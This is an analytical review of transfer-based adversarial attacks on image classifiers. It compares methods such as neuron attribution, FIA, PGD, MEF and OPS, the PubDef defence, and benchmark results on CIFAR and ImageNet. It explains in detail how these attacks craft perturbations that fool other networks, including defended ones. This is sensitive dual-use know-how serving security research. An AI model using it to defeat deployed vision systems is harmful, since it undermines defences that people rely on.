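| Exact attribution | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Average response | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Approximate attribution | 6 | −2 | 1 | 5 |

For neuron 1, the exact attribution is 3 × 2 in the first half plus 0 × 2 in the second, or 6. The approximation multiplies the average response by the total movement, which gives 1.5 × 4 = 6. The two agree because the neuron moves at a steady rate. Neuron 3 moves only in the second half, which is the only time the score responds to it. Its exact attribution is 2, but the approximation gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the approximate attributions no longer add up to the score.

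Neuron 1 also illustrates saturation. It contributed more than any other neuron, but on the real image the score no longer responds to changes in it, so a weight based on the clean gradient would be zero. FIA's masking might not help, because if blacking out 30% of the pixels lowered the activation from 4 to 2.8, the score still wouldn't respond.

### The loss and the parameter γ

The attack minimises a weighted sum that treats positive and negative attributions separately:

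loss = Σ f₊(Aⱼ) over neurons with Aⱼ ≥ 0 − γ · Σ f₋(−Aⱼ) over neurons with Aⱼ < 0

The functions f₊ and f₋ can amplify or dampen large attributions, and γ sets the importance of the neurons that oppose the correct label. At each step, the attack updates the attributions using the current activations but keeps the average responses fixed.

Suppose f₊ and f₋ leave the attributions unchanged and γ = 1. The initial loss is then 6 + 1 − 2 = 5. If the attack changes the activations from (4, 2, 2) to (3, 3, 2), the attributions become 4.5, −3 and 1, and the loss falls to 2.5. With γ = 0, the loss would fall only from 7 to 5.5, because raising neuron 2's activation would not affect it. With γ = 2, it would fall from 3 to −0.5.

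Zhang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often on other networks as γ increased to 1, and less often beyond that. They also tried logarithms, square roots, squares and exponentials for f₊ and f₋, but leaving the attributions unchanged worked best. Their main experiments use these settings, which reduce the loss to a plain sum of attributions.

That makes the attack much closer to FIA than the derivation suggests. The baseline's activations are constants, so they don't affect which image minimises the sum. Dropping them leaves FIA's loss, with the average responses as weights. FIA averages gradients over 30 masked copies of the image, while the neuron-attribution attack uses 30 dimmed copies. Zhang and colleagues also follow SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies. With one gradient for each dimmed copy, their attack needs 40 gradients in total, the same as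 FIA.

### The original ImageNet results

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images that their models classified almost perfectly. They computed attacks on Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-v2-152, using the usual ImageNet budget and ten steps. They tested the attacks on the same four networks and on five adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. All the feature attacks used momentum.

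The table averages their published success rates over all four surrogates, leaving out attacks on the surrogate itself.

| Attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum PGD | 46.3% | 20.1% |
| NRDM | 63.9% | 20.4% |
| FDA | 64.6% | 21.3% |
| FIA | 78.4% | 44.2% |
| Neuron attribution | 81.4% | 54.8% |

Neuron attribution raised FIA's success rate by only about three points on ordinary targets, but by more than ten on adversarially trained ones. The larger gain is probably real, because it exceeds the differences between the two papers' results for FIA. FIA's own paper tested two of the same surrogates against the same five targets, and its average was about four points higher than that of Zhang and colleagues for one surrogate and about four points lower for the other.

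The neuron-attribution attack succeeded on 93% to 98% of images on the surrogates themselves, slightly below momentum PGD's rate of more than 99%. Zhang and colleagues also combined the attacks with diverse input and a patch-wise method, then tested them against seven other defences, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The average success rates were 57.9% for neuron attribution, 52.0% for FIA and 40.1% for momentum PGD.

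These results showed that the attack was one of the strongest of its time, but every network in the main comparison belonged to the Inception or ResNet families. Its rank varies widely across later benchmarks.

### What later variants change

Most successors keep the weighted sum and try to improve the weights. FMAA, from *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022), updates FIA's weights at every step, carrying over part of the previous step's weights.

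*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the straight path from a black image with one that starts at the real image. Each step moves the image slightly in the direction given by the surrogate's gradient and adds random noise. The attack used the same layers as Zhang and colleagues and improved on the older attack by an average of 7.1% against adversarially trained targets. The gradient steps may contribute little to this improvement, though. The step size was 0.0025 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, so if both use the same scale, the noise was about a hundred times larger than the step. Much of the gain could come from averaging gradients over noisy images.

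BFA, the black-box feature-driven attack, takes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 benchmark, describe its aim as suppressing features specific to the surrogate and strengthening those that other networks are likely to use. BFA also changes FIA's loss to separate positive from negative factors. Earlier work had provided some evidence that such intermediate images are useful. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) found on CIFAR-100 that the result of 10 I-FGSM steps guided a middle-layer attack better than the result of 100, which they attribute to less overfitting.

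Because their weights are fixed, FIA and neuron attribution push the features in one direction, however many steps they take in the pixels. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that this amounts to a single step in feature space. Their attack instead changes the features directly several times, guided by each feature's importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the changed features.

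### Choosing the layer

The user of any of these attacks has to choose which layer to attack. Zhang and colleagues tried six layers in Inception-v3 and found that deep layers worked best on the surrogate, but middle layers transferred best. Wang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Inception-v3 and VGG-16. For each surrogate, they picked a few middle layers and chose between them by experiment. A real attacker can't test candidate layers on the target, and would have to hope that a layer that works on other networks also works there.

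*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) describes an earlier feature attack and a way to choose the layer using only the surrogate. It plots how strongly an attack disturbs each layer and chooses the layer at the last peak. This rule came from observation. Zhang and colleagues don't use it and instead name one layer for each of their four surrogates.

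The "middle" layer is at different relative depths in different networks. In ResNet-v2-152, the attack targets the end of the second block, which comes after 11 of 50 residual units, about a fifth of the way through. In a ResNet-50, the same block ends after 7 of 16 units, nearly halfway. For targeted feature attacks, *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) likewise chooses a layer separately for each of four convolutional networks.

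Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them, have no obvious counterpart to these blocks. The available evidence on them points in different directions:

- *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attacks on the middle layers of one transformer, DINOv2, did worst and attacks on its last layer did best. But the classifiers in that test read the last layer directly.
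- *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that attacking every layer worked best. Middle layers came second on transformers, while the last layer came second on convolutional networks. That test also concerned models adapted to new tasks, so it doesn't settle which layer is best for transfer between ordinary classifiers.

A poorly chosen dividing point can weaken the attack considerably. Li, Guo and colleagues moved the point through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, and its position affected every feature attack they tested, including neuron attribution. Their own attack, ILPD, keeps the final loss but shrinks the change in the features before passing it to the later layers, so the attack has to produce a larger change to have the same effect. ILPD outperformed neuron attribution most clearly at early layers.

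Sitawarin and colleagues had to choose a layer for each of 24 surrogates per dataset, including transformers and other designs for which the original method gives no instructions. They picked an early one, about a quarter of the way through each network. They couldn't run the attack on one VGG network, whose code overwrites activations during the computation, and they left out a surrogate that combines several architectures. The attack's rank in their comparison changes sharply between datasets, and its scores on many of the surrogates depend on an untuned choice of layer.

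## What did the comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet find?

Sitawarin and colleagues found that PGD and momentum PGD were among the best of 11 attacks on all three datasets. They were testing a defence they had built, PubDef, against as many attacks as they could, and the ranking was a by-product. This affected both what they measured and what they left out.

### The surrogates

For each dataset, the team used 24 trained networks as surrogates. Twelve were ordinary networks, mostly from public collections such as Hugging Face, and twelve came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attacks or damaged images. The team tried not to pick two networks with the same architecture or from the same paper. The ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates therefore range from ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, to vision transformers and CLIP, a model that matches pictures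 to text. The team trained one CIFAR-10 surrogate and four CIFAR-100 surrogates itself, partly because public CIFAR-100 models were harder to find.

They grouped the surrogates by training method, because in their experiments it affected the defence more than the architecture did. Some robust networks were trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞ attacks). Others were trained on attacks that limit the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (ℓ2 attacks). The rest were trained to handle corruption such as noise and blur.

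| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogates | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained to resist corruption | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Surrogates used to train PubDef | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Architecture of the PubDef target | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-50 |

RobustBench had no ℓ2-trained networks for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so those two datasets lack that group.

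### The defended target

PubDef rests on the idea that an attacker who relies on public models will produce attacks that the defender can produce too. The defender picks a few public surrogates, runs PGD on each of them, and trains the target to label the results correctly. The training loss for an image x with label y is

loss = L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y)

Here f is the target, L its loss on one image, xᵢ the PGD example computed on surrogate i, and πᵢ the weight that example receives. Ordinary adversarial training computes its attacks on the network being trained, so it has to recompute them whenever the weights change. PubDef's surrogates never change, so the defender can make all the examples in advance. The team made four versions of each training image per surrogate, each with ten PGD steps from a different random start. They estimate that making examples from four surrogates and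 then training for 50 rounds takes about as long as 26 rounds of ordinary adversarial training.

They arrived at this design by analyzing a small game. The attacker picks one of four surrogates and runs PGD on it, while the defender picks one of four networks, each trained against PGD from a single surrogate. If both sides play optimally, the defender's average accuracy is 73.0%. One network trained against all four attacks reaches between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on which surrogate the attacker uses.

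PubDef therefore trains on one surrogate from each group. The team first chose the most robust network in each robust group and an arbitrary ordinary network. They then measured the damage from attacks generated on each public surrogate, and replaced a chosen network if attacks from another in its group did much more damage. They made one replacement for CIFAR-100, one for ImageNet and none for CIFAR-10.

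So the surrogates outside the training set weren't entirely unseen, since the team had used their results to choose the training set. When the team instead picked a surrogate at random from each group, PubDef's accuracy under the strongest CIFAR-10 attack averaged 77.3%, compared with 88.6% for the chosen set.

### The attacks

The team ran 11 algorithms on each dataset's 24 surrogates: PGD, momentum PGD, pre-gradient momentum, DI, TI, Admix, neuron attribution, the combinations NI-SI-TI-DIM and NI-Admix-TI-DIM, and AutoPGD with each of its two losses. Neuron attribution had no result on one surrogate per dataset, so the comparison covers 263 of the 264 possible attacks on each. The team took or adapted the code from an existing public collection and checked it against the official version of each attack.

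The paper doesn't give the perturbation budget as a number, or the number and size of the steps in the test attacks. It gives a step count only for the PGD attack used to make training examples, which took ten steps. These settings could change the ranking, since step number and size affect both how well PGD transfers and how much momentum appears to help. The missing budget also makes it hard to compare the ImageNet results with those of the large benchmarks.

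### How well the target held up

The figures below are percentages of test images that each target labelled correctly. "Strongest" means the most damaging pair of surrogate and algorithm.

| Target | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Undefended | Strongest | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | None | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
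| Adversarially trained | Strongest | 68.8 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | None | 96.1 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| PubDef | Strongest | 88.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |

Some passages of the paper give 62.3% for PubDef on ImageNet instead of 63.0%. The 62.3% figure comes from a training run that weighted every PGD example equally, and the 63.0% figure from a run that put more weight on the attacks causing the largest loss.

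PubDef kept most of its accuracy under attack and lost little accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, its lead over earlier defences is 18 points in the table, but it shrinks to about 12 against a defence called TRS combined with adversarial training, which reached 39.1%. TRS trains several networks to make different mistakes, so an attack that fools one may fail on another.

The figures for the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may also be too low. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, and the list of surrogates includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same earlier work. The CIFAR-100 network also appears to be on the surrogate list for its dataset. If the experiment included those pairings, the attack used the target's own gradients and didn't have to transfer. The CIFAR-10 network isn't on the list for its dataset, and it kept 81% of its clean accuracy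 under attack, compared with 57% for the ImageNet network and 48% for the CIFAR-100 one.

Something similar might explain why the undefended networks' accuracy fell to exactly 0.0%. Transfer attacks usually leave some images correctly labelled, even when the attacker picks the best of many attacks. A surrogate nearly identical to the target could explain the zeros, but so could a large budget. None of this affects how the attacks rank against PubDef, a network the team trained itself.

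### Where PGD ranked

The results for single attacks appear in three heat maps, one per dataset. A heat map is a coloured grid, and here each cell holds PubDef's accuracy under one algorithm run on one surrogate. The team drew these conclusions from them:

- PGD and momentum PGD are among the best algorithms on all three datasets.
- Momentum PGD, Admix and NI-Admix-TI-DIM are generally the strongest across surrogates and datasets.
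- Neuron attribution is the strongest algorithm on CIFAR-10 and the weakest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.
- The strongest single attack on ImageNet is NI-Admix-TI-DIM computed on a ResNet-50 from Hugging Face.

Only the first of these statements mentions PGD. Elsewhere, Sitawarin and colleagues write more cautiously that PGD "usually performs well above average", which surprised them. Together, these statements suggest that plain PGD ranks fourth or fifth of the 11 attacks on a typical surrogate, behind momentum PGD and the two Admix attacks. This is still a good result, because PGD needs only a fifteenth of the computation that the Admix attacks usually use.

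The paper has no table of average ranks, but it has a small one that separates the attacks used to train PubDef from the rest. PubDef was trained only on PGD, so the paper's table shows how much PGD, with its best surrogate, reduced PubDef's accuracy. The table below rearranges those numbers. Each row gives PubDef's accuracy, in percent, under the strongest attack that uses that row's surrogates and algorithms.

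| Surrogates available | Algorithms available | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef's training surrogates | PGD | 90.3 | 52.6 | 70.6 |
| All 24 | PGD | 90.3 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| PubDef's training surrogates | All 11 | 90.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| All 24 | All 11 | 88.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |

An attacker limited to PGD but free to choose any surrogate could get within 1.7 points of the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.6 points on ImageNet.

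For an attacker with a free choice of surrogate, PGD came close to the strongest attack on CIFAR-100 but fell further behind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, PGD cut PubDef's accuracy by 23.6 points from its clean level and the strongest attack cut it by 25.4, so PGD did 93% as much damage. On CIFAR-10 the cuts were 5.8 and 7.5 points, or 77%, and on ImageNet they were 10.0 and 15.6 points, or 64%.

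The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly uncertain. Sitawarin and colleagues report PubDef's accuracy under the attacks it trained on as 90.3% in the paper but 92% in their conference slides. If the slides are right, PGD on those four surrogates was weaker than the table shows.

On ImageNet, an attacker restricted to PubDef's three training surrogates could still reach 63.0%, the same as one with all 24. Unless two attacks tied exactly, the winning ResNet-50 must therefore have been one of the three. PubDef had trained on PGD examples from this network, yet NI-Admix-TI-DIM still used it to produce perturbations that fooled PubDef. The target was also a ResNet-50, so the most damaging surrogate shared its architecture.

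### Did training on PGD hold PGD back?

PGD ranked well even though PubDef was trained only on PGD examples, which one would expect to weaken PGD more than the other attacks. This makes PGD's result more impressive.

In the table, an attacker who began with PGD on the training surrogates gained 2.0 points on ImageNet by switching to other surrogates and 7.6 points by switching to other algorithms. On CIFAR-100, new surrogates gained nothing and new algorithms gained 1.8 points. On CIFAR-10, neither change helped alone, but together they gained 1.7 points. At least on ImageNet, PubDef defended better against PGD on new surrogates than against new algorithms on the training surrogates.

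Either a handicap on PGD or a stronger Admix combination would produce that pattern. The study can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a second target trained in the same way on examples from another attack, such as Admix. If PGD overtook Admix on such a target, the training examples would explain much of the order.

If training the defense on PGD handicapped PGD in the comparison, much of that handicap seems to have spread to the other ten algorithms. PubDef, trained on PGD attacks from just four surrogates, had 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst of more than 250 attacks it had never seen. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may be more alike than researchers had assumed. Training on 8, 12 or all 24 surrogates raised accuracy under the strongest attack by only about a percentage point.

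### How firm the order is

The paper describes some algorithms as "generally" strongest without stating how it combines results from the 24 surrogates. Under the best-surrogate rule, NI-Admix-TI-DIM beats PGD on ImageNet by 5.6 points, but averaging over surrogates might narrow or even reverse that gap.

The differences on CIFAR-10 are also small. PubDef labels 96.1% of clean images correctly and 88.6% under the strongest attack, so nearly all 263 results must fall within a range of about 7.5 points. The team appears to have attacked all 10,000 test images, so chance in the choice of images probably isn't the main problem. The 1.7-point gap between PGD and the strongest attack is about 170 images.

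Chance variation in the target's training is a bigger concern. The team trained six versions of PubDef for each dataset that differed only in the weight given to PGD examples. Accuracy under the strongest attack varied from 57.3% to 63.0% on ImageNet, from 86.1% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 50.3% to 51.9% on CIFAR-100. These ranges are about as wide as the gaps between PGD and the strongest attack. The heat maps cover only one trained target per dataset, so they can't show whether retraining would change the order of the attacks. The order would stay the same if retraining weakened PubDef equally against all of them.

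The choice and setup of competitors probably also helped PGD finish above average. Two of the other ten algorithms are versions of AutoPGD, which wasn't designed for transfer. DI, TI and Admix ran without the momentum that researchers usually add to them, and neuron attribution ran on an untuned layer. The comparison probably favored momentum PGD too, because those three augmentation attacks lacked the one technique it uses. Only NI-SI-TI-DIM and NI-Admix-TI-DIM combine momentum with augmentation, and one of them produced the strongest attack on ImageNet.

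### An unusual target

The heat maps rank attacks only against PubDef, which is robust in a narrow sense. Attackers who had its weights could reduce its accuracy to 0% by running PGD for enough steps. The Square attack doesn't need the weights, because it queries the model and finds a damaging change by trial and error. After 1,000 queries, it left PubDef with 8.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.3% on CIFAR-100 and 32.3% on ImageNet. The team ran this test without any protection against repeated queries, which they expect a real operator to add.

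Many small changes can therefore fool PubDef, including on CIFAR-10, where transfer attacks rarely fooled it. Its training made it resistant to the kind of change that PGD finds on public networks, and the heat maps measure how far each algorithm departs from that kind of change while still managing to fool the network. Against an undefended network, an attack mainly has to avoid overfitting to its surrogate, which momentum and input augmentation were designed to prevent, so an algorithm could easily be good at one task and mediocre at the other.

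Sitawarin and colleagues also attacked undefended networks, but they report only the strongest attack's result, which was 0.0% on every dataset. This doesn't show whether PGD was the strongest attack or even ranked near the top. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, they likewise report one number per dataset and don't rank the attacks. The finding that PGD ranks high therefore applies only to three networks, all trained by one team with one method.

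### Later tests

A full replication would run the same 11 algorithms, with published settings, against several kinds of target on all three datasets. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) does part of this, testing attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with various pairings of surrogates and targets, some of them robust. But its attacks are computed on several surrogates at once, and some then query the target to refine the result. Its results therefore can't confirm or refute PGD's rank among single-surrogate attacks.

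Brau et al. give another reason to doubt the gains reported for new attacks. They found that existing methods failed to generalise to harder settings than earlier work used, and that refining an attack with queries gave little or no benefit, contrary to previous claims. Their benchmark doesn't include CIFAR-100, the dataset on which PGD came closest to matching the strongest attack.

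## Why do large ImageNet benchmarks put plain iterative attacks near the bottom?

I-FGSM, which takes the same steps as PGD but starts from the clean image, came last of 27 gradient-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Its success rate averaged 27.7%, compared with 38.3% for momentum PGD and 91.2% for OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark.

### What the benchmark measured

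Wang and colleagues sorted more than a hundred attacks into six families and ran them under shared settings. Most untargeted attacks used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps of 1.6/255 and a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

They tested the results on 12 other models. Seven are ordinary networks: VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, which are convolutional, and the transformers ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. The other five are defences:

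- an adversarially trained network;
- HGD, the denoiser that won the NIPS 2017 defence track;
- randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote;
- NRP and DiffPure, which try to remove the attacker's changes before a classifier sees the image.

The published averages also include the surrogate itself, which nearly every iterative attack fools nearly every time, so the table gives averages recomputed without it. TI, DI, Admix and neuron attribution all use momentum here.

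| Attack | Published average | Average without the surrogate | Average on the seven ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% | 28.5% |
| Momentum PGD | 38.3% | 33.1% | 34.3% |
| TI | 38.8% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
| Neuron attribution | 40.5% | about 37% | about 40% |
| DI | 49.6% | 45.6% | 50.9% |
| Admix | 56.6% | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 68.2% | 75.7% |
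| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% | 96.5% |

Leaving out the surrogate lowers I-FGSM's score by six points and OPS's by less than one. It also moves FGSM above two refinements of I-FGSM, I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM, which fall to 25.7% and 26.7%.

These raw success rates include the errors a target makes on clean images, which is probably why I-FGSM, FGSM and momentum PGD all score about 40% against the adversarially trained network.

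Newer attacks don't always do better. VMI-FGSM, a 2021 method, averages 52.7% with the surrogate included, and ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it score lower. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which left out strong older attacks. The benchmark and the PGN paper share two authors, but PGN finished well behind MEF and OPS.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

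The usual explanation for I-FGSM's low score is overfitting to the surrogate. I-FGSM fooled its surrogate on 99.6% of images, but VGG-16 on only 36.5% and ViT on 7.5%. One-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%, and it beat I-FGSM on all 12 of the other models.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao et al., 2022) found a similar order on commercial computer-vision services, where FGSM transferred better than PGD. The study predates PGN, MEF and OPS, so it did not test them against such services.

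Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, measured how the number of steps affects transfer from a ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. I-FGSM succeeded on 37.1% of images with two steps and on 15.5% with twenty. The benchmark's figures for the same pair of networks also fall, from 32.8% with one step to 17.7% with ten.

The usual ten steps are therefore a poor choice for I-FGSM. In the same paper, momentum PGD with ten steps reached 36.3% on Inception-v3, slightly less than I-FGSM with two steps. On this pair of networks, stopping early helped about as much as adding momentum.

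Attacking several surrogates at once should reduce overfitting, and it does improve transfer. Wang and colleagues ran a basic joint attack on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Its success rate averaged 52.2% on the nine other models, compared with 27.7% for momentum PGD run on ResNet-50 alone.

Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM also leaves part of the budget unused whenever a pixel's gradient changes sign. If the sign were random at every step, the pixel would end up, on average, 50% of the budget away from its original value after a two-step run, 25% after a ten-step run and 18% after a twenty-step run. Real gradients are steadier than that, but longer runs still tend to leave more of the budget unused.

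FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full 16/255, so its lead over I-FGSM fits this explanation too. But unused budget can't explain most of OPS's lead. OPS can't move any pixel further than FGSM does, yet it averages 90.4% against FGSM's 28.7%, so the direction of the change must matter far more than its size.

Tao, Dai and colleagues propose a third explanation, that the steps never get smaller. Ordinary gradient ascent moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the steps shrink near a peak. I-FGSM uses only the sign, which amounts to multiplying the gradient gᵢ of pixel i by a factor that grows as the gradient shrinks:

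α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

The attack can therefore keep jumping back and forth across a peak. Their remedy, MDCS, keeps this factor from increasing during a run. Adding it to momentum PGD raised the average success rate on six other networks from 35.2% to 39.4%. MDCS also multiplies the base step size by a number between 2 and 4, chosen by search, so some of the gain may come from larger steps.

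Their AutoAttack result counts against this explanation. AutoAttack includes AutoPGD, which halves its step size during the run, yet it averaged 16.8% on the same six networks, below I-FGSM's 20.4%. AutoAttack differs from I-FGSM in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate step size, but smaller steps late in the run evidently aren't enough to make an attack transfer. I think overfitting still best explains most of the gap between I-FGSM and the leaders, and that using ten small steps understates how well I-FGSM can transfer.

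### Averaging over nearby points

Many newer attacks average gradients from several points around the current image before each step. If the surrogate has a narrow quirk at one point, its gradient there may differ from the gradients nearby, and averaging reduces its effect on the step.

VMI-FGSM adds a correction to the gradient at the current image x, equal to the average gradient over nearby points x′ minus the gradient at x. In the benchmark's formula, the two copies of the gradient at x cancel:

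∇J(x) + (average of ∇J(x′) − ∇J(x)) = average of ∇J(x′)

The attack then adds this average to its running sum. VMI-FGSM averages 48.8% excluding the surrogate, almost 16 points more than momentum PGD. EMI-FGSM reaches 50.9%.

### Looking for flat regions

Other attacks search for flat regions where the surrogate's loss is high, because a narrow peak may be missing from a target with a slightly different loss surface.

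The table gives invented losses at three possible adversarial images and one small move to either side.

| Candidate | Left | Centre | Right | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4.7 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 8 | 6.7 | 3 |

I-FGSM would favour A, which has the highest loss at the centre. An attack that maximises the average loss would favour C, and one that maximises the lowest nearby loss would favour B. Suppose the target has the same loss surface shifted one place to the left or right, and mislabels an image when its loss exceeds 5. Then A fails for both shifts, C works for one, and B works for both.

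In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) classify earlier attacks by whether they improve the average or the worst case among nearby points. They ran two attacks of each kind for 100 steps on 100 images. After the success rates levelled off, successive updates had a similarity of 0.38 to 0.88 for the average-case attacks and only 0.10 to 0.25 for the worst-case ones. They conclude that average-case attacks settle too easily on a mediocre plateau, while worst-case attacks keep jumping between sensitive points.

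**PGN.** Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, introduced an attack that penalises the size of the gradient, since a large gradient means a steep slope. In simplified form, the attack maximises

J(x) − λ · ‖∇J(x)‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of this expression involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a whole image. PGN approximates them by comparing two ordinary gradients, one at x and one a short distance h downhill. If v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of ∇J(x), then

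gradient of ‖∇J(x)‖ ≈ (∇J(x) − ∇J(x − h·v)) / h

Substituting this into the objective's gradient gives a weighted mixture:

(1 − δ) · ∇J(x) + δ · ∇J(x − h·v), with δ = λ/h

The attack therefore raises the loss both at the point itself and partway down the slope from it. PGN computes this mixture at several random points around the current image, averages the results and applies momentum. Each sampled point needs two gradients, so 20 points would require 40 gradients per step, while PGD needs one.

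Qiu and colleagues combine the two kinds of flatness in an attack called maximin expected flatness (MEF). MEF looks near the current image for the neighbourhood with the lowest average loss, then changes the image to raise that average. Averaging makes the attack less sensitive to any single bad point, and searching for the lowest average is meant to stop the attack from settling in a flat region where the loss is low.

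MEF samples points and uses gradients from earlier computations to move them towards lower loss, because finding the weakest neighbourhood exactly would require another optimisation at every step. Qiu and colleagues report that reusing gradients halves the computation relative to PGN, so MEF would need about 20 gradients per step where PGN needs 40. They found that MEF beat PGN by 4% with half the computation and by 8% with the same amount. In the benchmark, MEF leads by 7.5 points when the surrogate is excluded.

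A flat region isn't useful if the loss there is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that PGN reaches flatter regions but with lower peak loss, because its random samples give an unsteady direction. The paper's attack, GGS, keeps the size of each sampling move random but takes its direction from the gradient at the previous sample.

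### OPS: many variants of one surrogate

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies model augmentation, the idea behind SI, on a larger scale. Its attack, OPS, simulates altered copies of the surrogate by combining random noise with random image transformations.

With default settings, each step runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
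2. Draw five random noise patterns, with limits between half the budget and three times the budget.
3. Add each pattern to the image and apply five randomly chosen transformations separately, which gives 25 altered images.
4. Compute the gradient through each altered image and average all 26 gradients.
5. Add the average to the running sum, then take an ordinary momentum PGD step.

A transformation consists of one to four operations, including common training augmentations, SI's brightness scaling, and DI's resizing and padding. The noise can exceed the budget because OPS uses it only to compute gradients, and the final image stays within the budget.

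More samples improve the result but require much more computation. The table shows Guo and colleagues' success rates for attacks transferred from a ResNet-18 to ViT, the hardest of their ordinary targets.

| Noise patterns × transformations | Gradients per step | Gradients in ten steps | Success rate on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 26 | 260 | 58.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| 30 × 30 | 901 | 9,010 | 76.3% |

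The gains level off at around 20 of each. Wang and colleagues refer readers to their code for each attack's parameters, so their results table doesn't show how much computation OPS used to reach 91.2%.

In the benchmark, OPS gained most on the targets where other attacks succeeded least often. It beat MEF by 3.5 points on VGG-16, but by 22 on ViT (90.6% to 68.4%) and by almost 45 on DiffPure (88.9% to 44.3%). DiffPure adds noise to an image before reconstructing it, so an attack computed on noisy images may work better against it.

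The benchmark is better evidence that OPS attacks often transfer than the theory behind them is. Guo and colleagues argue that the target lies near the surrogate in a space of possible networks, but they define distance as the difference in average loss. By that definition, two networks that make entirely different mistakes are at distance zero if their average losses match. A target can therefore be near the surrogate without misclassifying the same altered images.

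### Newer claims to first place

The strongest evidence of an attack outperforming OPS is for MDCS-OPS, which applies Tao, Dai and colleagues' step rule to OPS. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its success rate averaged 96.5% on six other ordinary networks, compared with 95.6% for OPS. It did slightly better on all six, but a lead of about one point on 1,000 images is small. The same rule lowered MEF's success rate on ViT from 65.3% to 58.7%.

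Several other attacks from 2025 and 2026 compete mainly with the flatness methods:

- Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, replace the sign step with one scaled by past momentum. They report that one version, AdaNCS, transfers best among optimisation-based attacks.
- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) introduces an attack for regions that only appear flat, and reports that it beat six baselines.
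- *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.
- Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, also try to flatten the path from the current image to a nearby low point. They report the best results in all their experiments.
- *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) builds its attack from many local changes, to avoid following a single gradient path.

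Each of these claims depends on the rivals that its paper chose, and the benchmark shows how unreliable such claims can be.

### The conflict with the PubDef comparison

In the PubDef comparison, PGD ranked about fourth or fifth of 11 attacks, momentum PGD was among the strongest, and neuron attribution was the weakest on ImageNet. In the 2026 benchmark, neuron attribution beat momentum PGD, and I-FGSM came last among the gradient-based attacks. That benchmark also used ImageNet, so the choice of dataset can't explain the reversal on its own.

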